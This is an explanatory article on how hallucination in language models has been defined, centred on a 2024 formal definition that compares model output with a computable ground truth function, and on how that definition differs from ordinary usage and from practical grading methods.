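# Defining hallucination as disagreement with a computable ground truth function, and the limits of the definition

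## What hallucination has meant, and what a computable function is

In artificial intelligence, hallucination usually means output from a language model that reads well but is false or unsupported. A language model is a program that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and produces more text in reply; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Researchers have written about hallucination in this sense since about 2018, mostly with informal definitions that disagree with one another. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proposed an exact definition, which compares a model's output with that of a computable function, and used it to argue that nobody can eliminate hallucination from language models, whatever their design or training. How far that result applies to real chatbots depends on how well the exact definition matches what people had meant by the word.

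### From psychiatry to chatbots

The word "hallucination" comes from the Latin *hallucinari*, to wander in the mind. Psychiatrists such as Jean-Étienne Dominique Esquirol later narrowed it to false perception without an external stimulus, as the survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) recounts. Computer scientists first used it favourably, for computer vision programs that filled in detail a picture lacked, for instance by sharpening a blurred image or painting in a missing patch. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) mentions this early use and explains the later, negative one by analogy. Hallucinated text looks as if it rests on something real, just as a hallucination feels real to the person who has it. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports one philosophical objection to this analogy, that a language model is indifferent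 to truth and so does not misperceive anything.

The negative sense took hold in machine translation. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, applied the word to translations "completely untethered from the source material", and found many of them with a simple search. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, described two common forms: detached output, which has nothing to do with the source sentence, and oscillatory output, which repeats the same words. They traced both to particular kinds of noise in the training data. A bilingual reader spots such cases at once, so nobody needed a careful definition. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022) describes hallucinations more broadly, as translations with content unfaithful to the source. This description can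 cover a translation that is unfaithful in only one word and still tethered to the source.

Hallucination is harder to define for summaries, because even a bad summary usually shares most of its content with the document. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, counted a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacked support in the document, though they allowed paraphrase and inference. For each of 500 BBC articles, three annotators checked five one-sentence summaries, four from models and one from a journalist. More than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations.

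Maynez and colleagues also introduced the distinction that most later work repeats. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the document, and an extrinsic one adds material from elsewhere. One of their articles reports that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. A model summarised it with the phrase "former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which is an intrinsic error because the article mentions both Khan and the office but does not connect them that way. Another model wrote "Nigel Goldsmith", an extrinsic error because there is no Nigel in the text. A third correctly gave the year of the election as 2016, which is also an extrinsic hallucination because the article does not mention the year. They called such cases factual hallucinations and argued that a summariser may add true background if it improves the summary. This made little difference in their data,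 since over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong.

Most people now meet the split in the form Ji and colleagues gave it. Intrinsic output contradicts the source, while extrinsic output can be neither confirmed nor refuted from it. If an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives 2021, the error is intrinsic. If an article on COVID-19 vaccines does not mention China and the summary adds that China has begun clinical trials, the addition is extrinsic, whether or not it is true. This change of wording moves some cases from one category to the other. The article on Goldsmith does not deny that Khan was once mayor, so under the new wording "former London mayor" looks extrinsic. A third version, from *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025), defines extrinsic output as inconsistent with the training data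 or with reality. Under that definition, the correct "2016" is presumably not a hallucination.

### Unfaithful to what, plausible to whom

According to Ji and colleagues, the most inclusive and standard definition of hallucination is text that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". The definition doesn't specify what the source is, and their survey shows that it varies by task. The source is a document in summarisation and a table of figures when a program turns data into prose. In dialogue it is the earlier conversation, perhaps with some reference text. In question answering it is general knowledge of the world, so "unfaithful" means little more than "false".

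The word's meaning shifted the same way with chatbots, since most users ask questions without attaching a document. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) describe how the word was first applied to ungrounded translations and later to fluent content that is factually wrong. They then describe its extension to agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, and whose unsuitable actions can count as hallucinations. They propose that anyone who uses the word should specify the reference world, which is the body of facts against which they judge the output.

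A more recent definition, from *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, covers "seemingly plausible but factually inaccurate or contextually disconnected responses". It does not specify who has to find the response plausible, and a wrong dose of a drug may look fine to a patient but absurd to a pharmacist. The survey lists the subjectivity of human interpretation among the reasons a precise definition is hard. One could instead treat plausibility as a property of the text, something like fluency, but that would exclude very little. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that current models are fluent by default. They would replace plausibility with confidence, so that a hallucination is a wrong answer given with no expression of doubt.

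That is one of several proposals, and the field has not settled on any of them. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 first authors. All but one thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four had done so in their own work. In *AI Hallucinations*, Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024) had already searched fourteen databases for definitions and found no consistent use of the term. The hallucination rates reported in two papers may well measure different things.

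### Strings, functions and programs

The exact definition of 2024 uses strings, which lets it avoid words like "plausible" and "source". A string is a finite sequence of symbols from a fixed, finite alphabet. For a language model, the symbols are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the alphabet is just the letters a and b, the strings, leaving aside the empty one, are a, b, aa, ab, ba, bb, aaa and so on. There are infinitely many, but listing shorter strings before longer ones, and alphabetically within each length, gives every string its own number. Counting from zero, ba is number 4.

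A function from strings to strings assigns exactly one output string to every input string. Reversal, for example, takes ab to ba and aab to baa. One can picture such a function as a table with two columns and infinitely many rows. The definition doesn't require a method for computing the outputs.

A function is computable if some program can work out its output from its input. It is a *total computable function* if the program halts with an output on every input. Reversing a string is one example. By contrast, a program that keeps adding the letter "a" to the end of its input until the result ends in "b" does not compute a total function. It stops immediately on "ab", which already ends in "b", but runs forever on "ba", because adding more "a"s never produces a string that ends in "b".

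The definition of a computable function sets no limit on time or memory, so a program that would need longer than the age of the universe still counts. A function can also be computable without anyone knowing which program computes it. For example, one function outputs "yes" for every input if Julius Caesar was left-handed, and "no" for every input if he was not. It is computable because one of two very short programs computes it, although historians may never find out which. Other functions cannot be computed by any program. The best-known example is the function that determines whether any given program will eventually halt.

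A set is *computably enumerable* if a program can list its members one after another, possibly without end. The strings of even length form such a set, and so do the programs that eventually halt, though this is less obvious. The listing program runs the first program for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on, and prints the name of each program that halts. Every program that halts eventually appears on the list, but if a given program has not appeared yet, the list alone doesn't show whether it ever will. Being able to list a set is therefore a weaker condition than being able to decide what belongs to it.

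The members of such a set can also be functions, listed as programs that compute them. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli rely on one such list. They note that all current language models run in polynomial time, meaning that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A program can list all functions computable in polynomial time by pairing every possible program with every time limit of that form, and adding a clock that stops the program with a default output when the time is up. This one list therefore covers every language model in use and any larger model built along the same lines.

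### Learning a function from examples

Learning a function from examples means working out the whole table from some of its rows. Suppose a learner sees that ab goes to ba and that aab goes to baa. Both reversal and the rule "put all the b's first" fit these pairs. A third pair, aba to aba, rules out the second rule, which would have given baa, but it doesn't prove that the function is reversal. A function that reverses every string of up to a thousand letters and returns a single a for anything longer also fits all three pairs, as do infinitely many others. A finite number of examples fixes the function only on those inputs. The learner has to guess the rest, and whether the guess is good depends on which functions were possible to begin with.

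Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli describe training as a stream of pairs, each an input with its correct output. The training procedure updates the model after each pair. A *model state* is the model after a given number of pairs, starting with the untrained model before the first. Training may use any finite number of pairs. Most actual training instead consists of predicting how ordinary text continues. The same opening words continue in many different ways in such text, so a real corpus is not a set of rows from the table of any one function.

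### A language model as a function

A language model produces its reply one token at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary from the text so far, a decoding rule picks one, and the program adds it to the text. This repeats until the model produces a stopping token or the reply reaches a maximum length. The probabilities depend on the text and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, represent a language model as a function from text to text with the weights as its parameters.

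If the weights stay fixed and the decoding rule is deterministic, the same prompt always produces the same reply, so the model is a function from strings to strings. One such rule is to always take the most probable token and, in a tie, the one that comes first in the vocabulary. The function is computable because each step is ordinary arithmetic, and total because the maximum length guarantees that every reply ends. Prompts too long for the model still have a defined output as long as the program does something definite with them, such as cutting them short or returning an error message. On real hardware, small rounding differences between runs can change the reply to the same prompt, but the theory ignores these differences.

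Most chatbots sample, which means that they draw the next token at random according to the probabilities instead of always taking the most probable one. Settings such as "temperature" control how often the less likely tokens come up. Kim and colleagues compared replies under five decoding settings and found that a Llama model gave exactly the same text only 34% of the time, although their classification of its errors agreed 85% of the time. With sampling, a prompt determines the probability of each possible reply rather than a single reply.

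Computers normally produce their "random" choices by a fixed calculation from a starting number, the seed, so a model is still a function if its input includes the seed as well as the prompt. The theory can then cover the model, but it remains unclear what counts as getting a question right, since the model may succeed with one seed and fail with the next. The standard could be success with one seed, with most seeds or with all of them. In their experiments, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli ran each model with three seeds and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded. In their theory, they set the issue aside by treating every trained model as a total computable function and leaving out temperature and similar settings.

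### Why testing could not answer the question

By 2024 there were many benchmarks for hallucination and many methods for reducing it. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli asked whether it could be eliminated completely, and observed that experiments cannot answer this because nobody can try every possible input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 different prompts that are only ten tokens long. If a model passes a million tests, we know it is right on those million inputs, but infinitely many functions agree with it on all of them and differ somewhere else.

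Failures are not conclusive either. A wrong answer shows only that one model, in one state, can make errors, while a claim that hallucination is inevitable has to cover all models, including larger ones and those trained with future methods. Only a proof can do that, and a proof needs a definition that determines, for any model and any input, whether the output is correct. The informal definitions cannot do this, and Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli did not think they could write such a definition for the real world either, because formally defining what real sentences mean is itself an unsolved problem. So they studied hallucination in a formal world of computable functions, where "correct output" has an exact meaning.

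## Adding binary numbers: the formal definition at work

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) illustrate a correct output with the sum of the binary numbers 10 and 11, which is 101. Binary notation uses only the digits 0 and 1, so 10 is two, 11 is three and 101 is five. Addition is a good first test for their definition because nobody disputes the answers and a short program can compute all of them.

### Formal worlds, training and Definition 4

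Let S be the set of all strings. A *ground truth function* f gives one correct output, f(s), for every string s in S. The *formal world* of f is the set of all pairs (s, f(s)). Training samples come from this set, so they never contain wrong answers, unlike real training data, which contain many.

Addition needs only three symbols in the alphabet, 0, 1 and +. For the input string 10+11, f returns 101. But S also contains strings such as 0110 and 1++0, which are not sums of two numbers, and f needs an output for those too. Any fixed, computable choice will do, so suppose that f returns + for every such string. The function also determines the form of the answer. The string 0101 also means five, but it is a wrong answer to 10+11 because f returns 101.

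`h[0]` is the untrained model, and `h[i]` is its state after i training pairs. The training procedure may stop at any point and return the current state. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli use the same numbering for training pairs and strings, so an endless stream of pairs would reach every string, though each state has been trained on only finitely many. They require only that the update rule produce computable states. A neural network qualifies, and so does a program that only stores what it receives.

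Their Definition 4 then says that a model h is hallucinating with respect to f if

`∀i ∈ ℕ, ∃s ∈ S such that h[i](s) ≠ f(s)`

A model hallucinates if, no matter how many training examples it has seen, it gives an incorrect output on at least one input. To show that a model is not hallucinating, one needs a single i for which `h[i](s) = f(s)` on every input s.

Here, a *mismatch* is an input on which a given state's output differs from that of f. An *error-free state* has no mismatches. A *hallucinating model* is a model with no error-free state, and only this last term corresponds to Definition 4.

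### Three learners

Three hypothetical programs receive the same training data. The data begin with 10+11, 1+1 and 1+10, each with its correct sum, followed by all the other strings in some order.

The memoriser stores every pair it receives. If an input is in its store, it returns the stored output, and otherwise it returns 0.

The late learner returns 0 for every string until it receives its third example. After that, it adds perfectly and returns + for every string that is not a sum. The update rule is unrestricted, so the third example might activate an adding program the learner already had, even though three examples are too few to teach addition from scratch.

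The flawed adder computes f correctly from the start for every input except 1101+1011 (thirteen plus eleven). It returns 11001 for that sum instead of 11000, and still does so after the sum has appeared in training.

After three examples, their outputs on four inputs look like this:

| Input | Correct output | Memoriser | Late learner | Flawed adder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10+11 | 101 | 101 | 101 | 101 |
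| 100+1 | 101 | 0 | 101 | 101 |
| 1101+1011 | 11000 | 0 | 11000 | 11001 |
| 1++0 | + | 0 | + | + |

The memoriser is a hallucinating model because, however many examples it has stored, there is a longer sum that is not among them and whose answer is not 0. The flawed adder is also a hallucinating model, because every one of its states gets 1101+1011 wrong. The late learner is not a hallucinating model, because a single error-free state is enough to rule that out, and `h[3]` is error-free even though the first three states, `h[0]`, `h[1]` and `h[2]`, are wrong on infinitely many inputs.

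These verdicts have little to do with what a user would notice. A user who asks the late learner for 10+11 before its third example gets 0, and being told that the model is not hallucinating doesn't help them. The flawed adder could be used for years by someone who never asks for the one sum it gets wrong.

### The order of the quantifiers

The flawed adder always gets the same input wrong, whereas the memoriser gets each string right once it has appeared in the training data, and every string eventually appears. At every stage of training, however, the memoriser still gets some strings wrong that it has not yet seen.

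Definition 4 covers both the flawed adder and the memoriser because of the order of its quantifiers. "For every state there is an input" allows the input to differ from state to state. If the order were reversed, so that every state had to get the same input wrong, the flawed adder would still be a hallucinating model but the memoriser would not.

Leaving out the word "every" makes a bigger difference. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, summarises the 2024 argument as saying that some f differs from a model's output "at a certain training stage". Taken literally, this would mean that being wrong at one stage is enough, so the late learner would count as hallucinating. Almost any model would too, because an untrained model gets nearly everything wrong, and showing this would not require a theorem. Cossio puts the quantifiers in the right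 order, stating that at every training stage, the output for at least one input does not match the ground truth.

The verdict on the memoriser also depends on S being infinite. Bowen Xu objects that a real model's inputs and outputs have limited length, so there are finitely many of them, and a training set could contain them all given enough data and resources. If inputs are limited to five symbols, for example, there are only 364 of them, counting the empty string, and the memoriser is error-free once it has seen them all. But adding two twenty-digit binary numbers takes 41 symbols, and there are about 5.5 × 10^19 strings of up to that length. At a million examples a second, the memoriser would need about 1.7 million years to see them all. An error-free memoriser is therefore possible in principle under a length limit, but impractical to build unless the limit is very short. The flawed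 adder still hallucinates under any limit that allows its nine-symbol sum.

### Wrong answers along the way

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli remark in an appendix that a model can be hallucination-free by their test while making an unbounded, but finite, number of mistakes. Their example uses the functions that output 0 on all but finitely many strings, and a learner that reproduces the examples it has seen and answers 0 everywhere else.

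This learner is the memoriser again. Suppose the ground truth function has an output other than 0 for exactly fifty strings. Once all fifty have appeared in the training data, the memoriser makes no more mistakes. If there are a million such strings, it may make a million mistakes first, one for each string, before it stops making them. This class of functions is unlearnable in online learning, a branch of learning theory that counts a learner's mistakes as the examples come in, because no number fixed in advance limits the mistakes, but under Definition 4 the memoriser learns every function in the class.

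The same program is therefore a hallucinating model when f is addition but not when f is 0 almost everywhere. Under this definition, calling a model "hallucinating" requires naming the ground truth function.

### A good state that nobody uses

Definition 4 does not require the error-free state to last, or to be the one that people use. If a developer stops training the late learner after two examples and releases it, the released program answers 0 to every question. The model still does not count as hallucinating, because a third example would have corrected it.

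Suppose instead that the late learner adds perfectly after its third example, loses the ability at its fourth and never recovers it. This relapsing learner is not a hallucinating model, because the state `h[3]` was error-free, even though every later state is useless. The developer also could not have recognised `h[3]` as error-free by testing it.

The 2024 proofs borrow from learning theory, which usually defines success more strictly. The survey *Probabilistic Inductive Inference* gives a standard definition for functions, under which a learner identifies f in the limit if, from some point on, it keeps proposing the same program and that program computes f. *Mapping Monotonic Restrictions in Inductive Inference* (2020) traces the idea to E. Mark Gold's 1967 work. It also describes a looser version, behaviourally correct learning, in which the program may keep changing as long as every version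 from some point on is correct. The late learner meets both definitions, and the relapsing learner meets neither.

A third criterion, finite learning, is closer to the situation of a developer who has to release something. *Probabilistic Inductive Inference* also covers this criterion, which allows the learner only one conjecture and requires it to be correct. The late learner would pass this test if released after three examples, but not after two.

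Learning theory is more lenient in another respect, since some of its criteria allow errors, called anomalies, in the learner's final answer. *Combining Models of Approximation with Partial Learning* (2015) defines such versions of behaviourally correct learning for sets of strings. In one version, each conjecture from some stage on may have at most a given number of errors, and in another it may have any finite number. *Learning from Informants* (2018) describes similar criteria for functions, where the learner has to find a program that approximates f well enough, and reports that the criteria form a hierarchy as the permitted number of errors rises.

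For addition, the flawed adder would pass with a tolerance of one error. The memoriser would fail with any finite tolerance, because each of its states is wrong on infinitely many inputs. Allowing some errors therefore seems more useful for distinguishing the two programs than Definition 4, which allows none and gives both the same label. But Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli wanted to know whether anyone could eliminate hallucination completely, and for that question it makes sense to allow no errors.

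### Models, states and single inputs

Definition 4 applies "hallucinate" to models, but Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli also apply it to states and to single inputs. Their first theorem is that every state of every model in a certain list will hallucinate with respect to some f. In the proof, a state counts as hallucinating if it gives one wrong output. Their second theorem is that the states hallucinate "on infinitely many inputs". There the word refers to mismatches on single inputs, as it does in one of the paper's diagrams.

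Their experiments also stay at the lower levels. Each test used a finished version of a Llama or GPT model, which is one state, on particular prompts. A failure by GPT-4 doesn't show whether it had an error-free state earlier in its training or would have reached one later, though either seems very unlikely.

The shifting does no harm in the proofs, because they reason from the bottom up: if every state has a mismatch, the model is a hallucinating model. Reasoning in the other direction is risky. Knowing that h is a hallucinating model doesn't tell us that h is wrong about 10+11, or give us reason to suspect any particular answer, since the flawed adder is right about every sum but one. And h escapes the label if just one of its states is error-free, so the version people use could still be wrong about everything.

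The later paper *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination for single inputs from the start. A model hallucinates on an input if its output lies outside the *acceptable-output set*, the set of all outputs that count as correct for that input. The model is one fixed computable function, and training is a separate procedure that turns a dataset into a model. By this definition, the late learner hallucinates on 10+11 after two examples but not after three, which is surely how a user would describe it. The set could also include both 101 and 0101, so that a correct sum with a leading zero would no longer be an error.

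*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) restates the first theorem as saying that every model state "hallucinates on at least one input". This wording is clearer than the original because it specifies both the state and the input. The paper later introduces a "hallucination risk", the probability of a factually incorrect output on a random query. This risk is a rate of wrong answers, and we can infer almost nothing about it from the theorem, which guarantees only that each state gives at least one wrong answer.

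### Probability, plausibility, confidence and cause

Definition 4 does not include probability, so a mismatch counts equally whether people ask the question every day or never. The flawed adder counts as hallucinating whether its one mistake is on 1+1, which users would find within minutes, or on a sum of two 1,000-digit numbers, which they would probably never find.

The definition also leaves out plausibility. When the flawed adder gives 11001 for 1101+1011, the answer has the right length and is off by one, so a person in a hurry would accept it. The memoriser's answer, 0, is obviously wrong. Only the first looks like a hallucination in the usual sense of a plausible error, but both count as hallucinations under the definition because both differ from the ground truth.

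The definition also does not account for confidence. A state's output is a string, and it is correct only if it is the same string as f(s). With a larger alphabet, a model could reply "101, I think", but this would be wrong because it is not the string 101. A refusal to answer would be wrong for the same reason, unless f(s) is itself a refusal. Bowen Xu objects that "I don't know" differs from the ground truth but should not simply count as a wrong answer.

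Finally, Definition 4 counts an error as a hallucination whatever its cause, while for Bowen Xu the cause decides whether it is one. Xu distinguishes three sources of error. The world may change after the model has learned about it, which produces outdated knowledge. The model may contradict its training data, which is false memorisation. Or it may wrongly extend past experience to new cases, which is false generalisation. Only the last two count as hallucination, and only false generalisation is supposed to be inevitable, since a developer can in principle correct a model on any fact in its training data.

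On this account, the flawed adder's mistake is false generalisation until 1101+1011 appears in training, after which it is false memorisation and correctable. The output is 11001 in both cases, so Definition 4 does not distinguish them. The memoriser's zeros are always false generalisation, though it hardly generalises. Bowen Xu uses integer addition as an example of a task where listing every case in the training data would be infeasible and unnecessary, because models can be expected to extend basic arithmetic correctly to new numbers. By that standard, the memoriser's failure is more basic than the flawed adder's bug, because it has not learned a way to add new numbers.

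## One question about sharks: formal error compared with plausible falsehood

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli also give an example in ordinary English. If f answers questions, its formal world could pair the input "Is shark a fish or mammal?" with the output "Fish.", which would then be the only correct output under their definition of a formal world. Their introduction describes hallucination more conventionally, as "plausible but factually incorrect or nonsensical information". A reply to the shark question may count as a hallucination under only one of the two descriptions.

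| Reply | Formal verdict | Ordinary verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Fish." | Match | Correct |
| "A shark is a fish." | Mismatch | Correct |
| "Mammal." | Mismatch | Hallucination |
| "Sharks are mammals, closely related to dolphins. Like dolphins, they breathe air through lungs and feed their young on milk." | Mismatch | Hallucination |
| "fsh;; mamm 7 7" | Mismatch | An error, but not usually a hallucination |
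| "Fish.", picked at random from the two options | Match | Correct, though some would object |

The formal verdicts here concern one reply from one model state, not the whole model.

"A shark is a fish." and "Fish" without the full stop are both mismatches because they are different strings from "Fish." Suppose f answers factual questions in single words, while a model, in every state, answers them truthfully but in complete sentences. Under this definition, it is a hallucinating model.

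The meaningless string is a mismatch for the same reason. In their informal discussion, however, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli treat nonsense as a separate failure. They place models on a spectrum from a "clueless token predictor" with meaningless output to an ideal model that is always right. The models in between are comprehensible most of the time but occasionally hallucinate. Ji and colleagues include nonsensical text in their definition, but they add that hallucinated text seems fluent and is hard to catch at first glance. A reader could believe "Mammal." but would see immediately that "fsh;; mamm 7 7" is not an answer.

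The formal definition and the ordinary sense of hallucination both count "Mammal." and the paragraph about dolphins as wrong, but for different reasons. Under the formal definition, both replies differ from "Fish.", so each counts as one mismatch. In the ordinary sense, they are wrong because they are false and a reader might believe them. The paragraph is worse by the ordinary standard because it supports its claim with invented anatomy.

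### What exactness gains

Given a program for f, a person can check a reply by running the program and the model state on the same question and comparing the two outputs symbol by symbol. Both programs halt on every input, so the check always ends with a yes or a no. The person doesn't need to know anything about sharks or judge whether the reply sounds plausible.

Human verdicts are less stable. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, had two annotators label 400 answers to trivia-style questions after looking up the facts. The annotators disagreed on 44 of them, so a third person decided those. Feng and colleagues also tested language models as judges, which scored each answer between 0 and 1. Two runs of the same judge on the same answer differed by about 0.02 on average, whereas exact matching gives the same result on every run.

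All this depends on having f. Nobody has a program that returns the correct answer to every English question, and Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli don't claim to have one. They cite Kees van Deemter's *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (2024) on how hard it is to define real-world meaning formally. In practice, evaluators have a list of questions, each with one or a few reference answers.

### One meaning, many sentences

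Bowen Xu objects to the assumption of a single correct answer because several sentences can express the same meaning, and one sentence can have several meanings. As answers to the shark question, "Fish." and "A shark is a fish." mean the same thing. *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (Reiter, 2025) gives an example of a sentence with more than one meaning, taken from basketball reports. Readers disagreed about whether "The Bucks' frontcourt did most of the damage" was a hallucination, because some took "frontcourt" to mean three players and others two.

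A defender of the 2024 definition could reasonably reply that the wording of f's answers is a convention, like writing binary numbers without leading zeros, and that a model learns it from the training pairs along with the facts. But ordinary text doesn't follow one convention, and a chatbot's training data states the fact about sharks in many wordings. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli were also more lenient than the definition in their own experiments. When they asked models to list strings, they accepted lists with repeated entries, so more than one output could be correct.

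They avoid most of the difficulty with another example, in which f labels statements as true or false and "A shark is a mammal." gets the output "false". They argue that answering a question and judging a proposed answer are equivalent tasks if each input has a unique correct output and time is unlimited. A model that can judge answers can find the right one by trying every string in turn, and a model that can produce the right answer can judge any other by comparing the two. This comparison fails if several answers are correct, because being able to produce "Fish." doesn't settle whether "A shark is a fish." is also acceptable.

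### How graders decide that two answers match

Feng and colleagues measured how often exact matching misjudges answers. In a pilot study, they collected answers from two language models to questions from three benchmarks. People judged 115 of the answers correct and 26 wrong. Exact matching against the reference answers rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers, or 42%, and accepted none of the wrong ones. Some rejected answers were paraphrases, but some reference lists were also incomplete or partly wrong. In a later sample, with answers from five other systems, exact matching rejected about 82% of the correct answers.

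A looser rule accepts any reply that contains a reference answer, ignoring capitals and punctuation. In the pilot study, it reduced the number of wrongly rejected answers from 48 to 19 but accepted two wrong answers. For example, the rule would accept "A shark is not a fish" if the reference answer were "fish".

Such grading errors also affect how evaluators judge a model's confidence. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the truth, counted as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. In one case from the pilot study, a model gave a correct answer with confidence 1.00, which an adjustment rule lowered to 0.72. With the answer counted as correct, the original confidence scores 0 and the adjusted one 0.28² ≈ 0.08. But exact matching counted the answer as wrong, so the scores became 1 and 0.72² ≈ 0.52,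 and the adjusted confidence looked better. Over the whole pilot test, the rules chosen using exact matching seemed to improve the Brier score by 0.239 but worsened it by 0.103 when measured against human labels. On fresh questions, the score worsened by only 0.017, which may have been due to chance.

Many evaluators now use a language model to decide whether two answers match. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives the example of a model that answers "the FBI" when the reference answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation". In *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), the graders for search questions try exact matching first and use a judge only if that fails, so the easy cases get a repeatable check that needs little compute.

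Whoever writes the judge's instructions has to choose what counts as a match. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) lists conditions under which an answer is correct, including equivalence in meaning and "correct vagueness". Its judge was right about 92% of the time on short answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) uses separate instructions for questions with several right answers, where a reply may name only some of them as long as everything it names is right. Its judge agreed with a human annotator in at least 98% of sampled cases.

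The human annotator in that comparison followed the same guidelines as the judge, so the high agreement shows mainly that the judge applied them as intended. Feng and colleagues set a harder test by having annotators look up the facts without seeing the reference answers. Compared with these annotators, judges that relied on the references were too strict, underrating correct answers by an average of 16 to 20 points out of 100. Feng and colleagues built a grader that accepts answers matching the references and checks the rest against facts retrieved from Wikipedia. It reduced the shortfall to about 8 points, but was more lenient towards wrong answers than the strictest judge.

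### Acceptable-output sets

The acceptable-output sets of Suzuki and colleagues allow for several correct answers. With F₀(s), the set for the input s, in place of the single output f(s), a model h hallucinates on s if

`h(s) ∉ F₀(s)`

The 2024 definition of a correct output is the special case in which each set has exactly one member. Suzuki and colleagues require every set to have at least one, because an empty set would make error trivially unavoidable. They argue that even a question without a yes-or-no answer has an acceptable reply. For example, if asked whether the continuum hypothesis (a conjecture about the sizes of infinite sets) is true, a model could acceptably reply that the standard axioms of set theory can neither prove nor disprove it.

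For the shark question, the set would contain "Fish.", "A shark is a fish." and many other sentences. The paraphrase in the table is then no longer an error, which answers Bowen Xu's objection about single answers. The other five verdicts stay the same. The meaningless string, "Mammal." and the paragraph about dolphins are still outside the set, and the guessed "Fish." is still inside it.

The definition does not specify how to draw up the set of acceptable answers. Suzuki and colleagues describe it as "not semantic but rather formal" and say that nobody will ever know F₀ completely. No list can be complete, because one can always add another true sentence about sharks to a correct reply. Existing lists are short. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 2,170 questions about images, with an average of 1.65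 acceptable answers each. If each of the 900 yes-or-no questions has one acceptable answer, the open questions average about 2.1.

Short lists of reference answers can leave out correct ones. The questions in the later sample by Feng and colleagues came from a dataset that labels answers by comparing them with references. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the answers labeled incorrect in that dataset are factually correct.

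Replacing f with F₀ can also remove the guarantee that replies can be checked mechanically. Suzuki and colleagues deliberately don't assume that F₀ is computable, so there may be no program that decides whether a given reply is in the set. A program that lists the set's members wouldn't be enough, because we would eventually find "A shark is a fish." on the list but could never rule out that "Mammal." appears later.

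A language model used as a judge could instead define the set of acceptable replies. The judge is a computable function if its weights and random seed are fixed, so the check would be mechanical again. But the judge's mistakes would become part of the ground truth. If it accepted "A shark is a large sea mammal", that reply would be correct by definition.

Zhou and colleagues take a different approach in one of their measures, which also uses a list of known wrong answers. A reply counts as a hallucination only if it resembles one of these or a judge decides it matches one. With "Mammal." on the list, "fsh;; mamm 7 7" would presumably not count, in agreement with ordinary usage. But "Reptile." might not count either, although it is false and someone might believe it.

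### Degrees of error and misleading truths

A reply is either in the acceptable-output set or outside it, so the repair does not allow for degrees of error. Reiter argues that a yes-or-no verdict is too simple for real use. If a program summarises a consultation between a doctor and a patient, wrongly reporting that the patient was vomiting could lead to the wrong treatment, while making the same error about the patient's wife probably would not. A system that makes more errors may therefore be preferable if fewer of them are harmful.

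The judge in *Judge's Verdict* (2025) scores a reply as 0, 2 or 4 for no, partial or exact alignment with the reference. It scores each reply twice, changing the order of the texts, then averages the two scores and rescales the average to between 0 and 1, so scores of 2 and 4 give 0.75. The result measures closeness to the reference rather than harm.

Zhou and colleagues give each question a risk weight from 1 to 5. Suppose a test has two questions, one about sharks with weight 1 and one about a drug dose with weight 5. A model that gets only the dose question wrong has an error score of 5/6, and one that gets only the shark question wrong has 1/6. Without the weights, both would score 1/2.

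They also split replies into single claims and calculate the share that is unsupported or contradicted. The paragraph about dolphins contains roughly six claims. The two about dolphins are true (they breathe air through lungs and feed their young on milk), and the four about sharks are false, so its error rate is 67%. The reply "Mammal." contains one false claim, so its error rate is 100%. The shorter reply has the higher error rate, although the paragraph contains four times as many false claims. Measuring the degree of error therefore requires further choices, such as whether to count false claims or calculate their share.

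Some true replies are bad answers. "Many sharks give birth to live young, as most mammals do" is true, but in reply to the shark question it would lead many readers to the wrong conclusion. Reiter thinks that any statement that leads readers to believe something untrue should count as a hallucination, even if it is literally true. The 2024 definition rejects the reply about live young only because it isn't "Fish." Someone choosing a set of acceptable outputs can exclude the reply because it is misleading, but they have to judge how readers will take it.

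### Luck and indifference to truth

The answer in the last row of the table is right by luck. Philosophers who study knowledge generally hold that a lucky true belief isn't knowledge. In an example from Bertrand Russell, a man looks at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time. His belief about the time is true, but he doesn't know the time. Leaving aside whether language models have beliefs, a model state that picks "Fish." at random is in much the same position.

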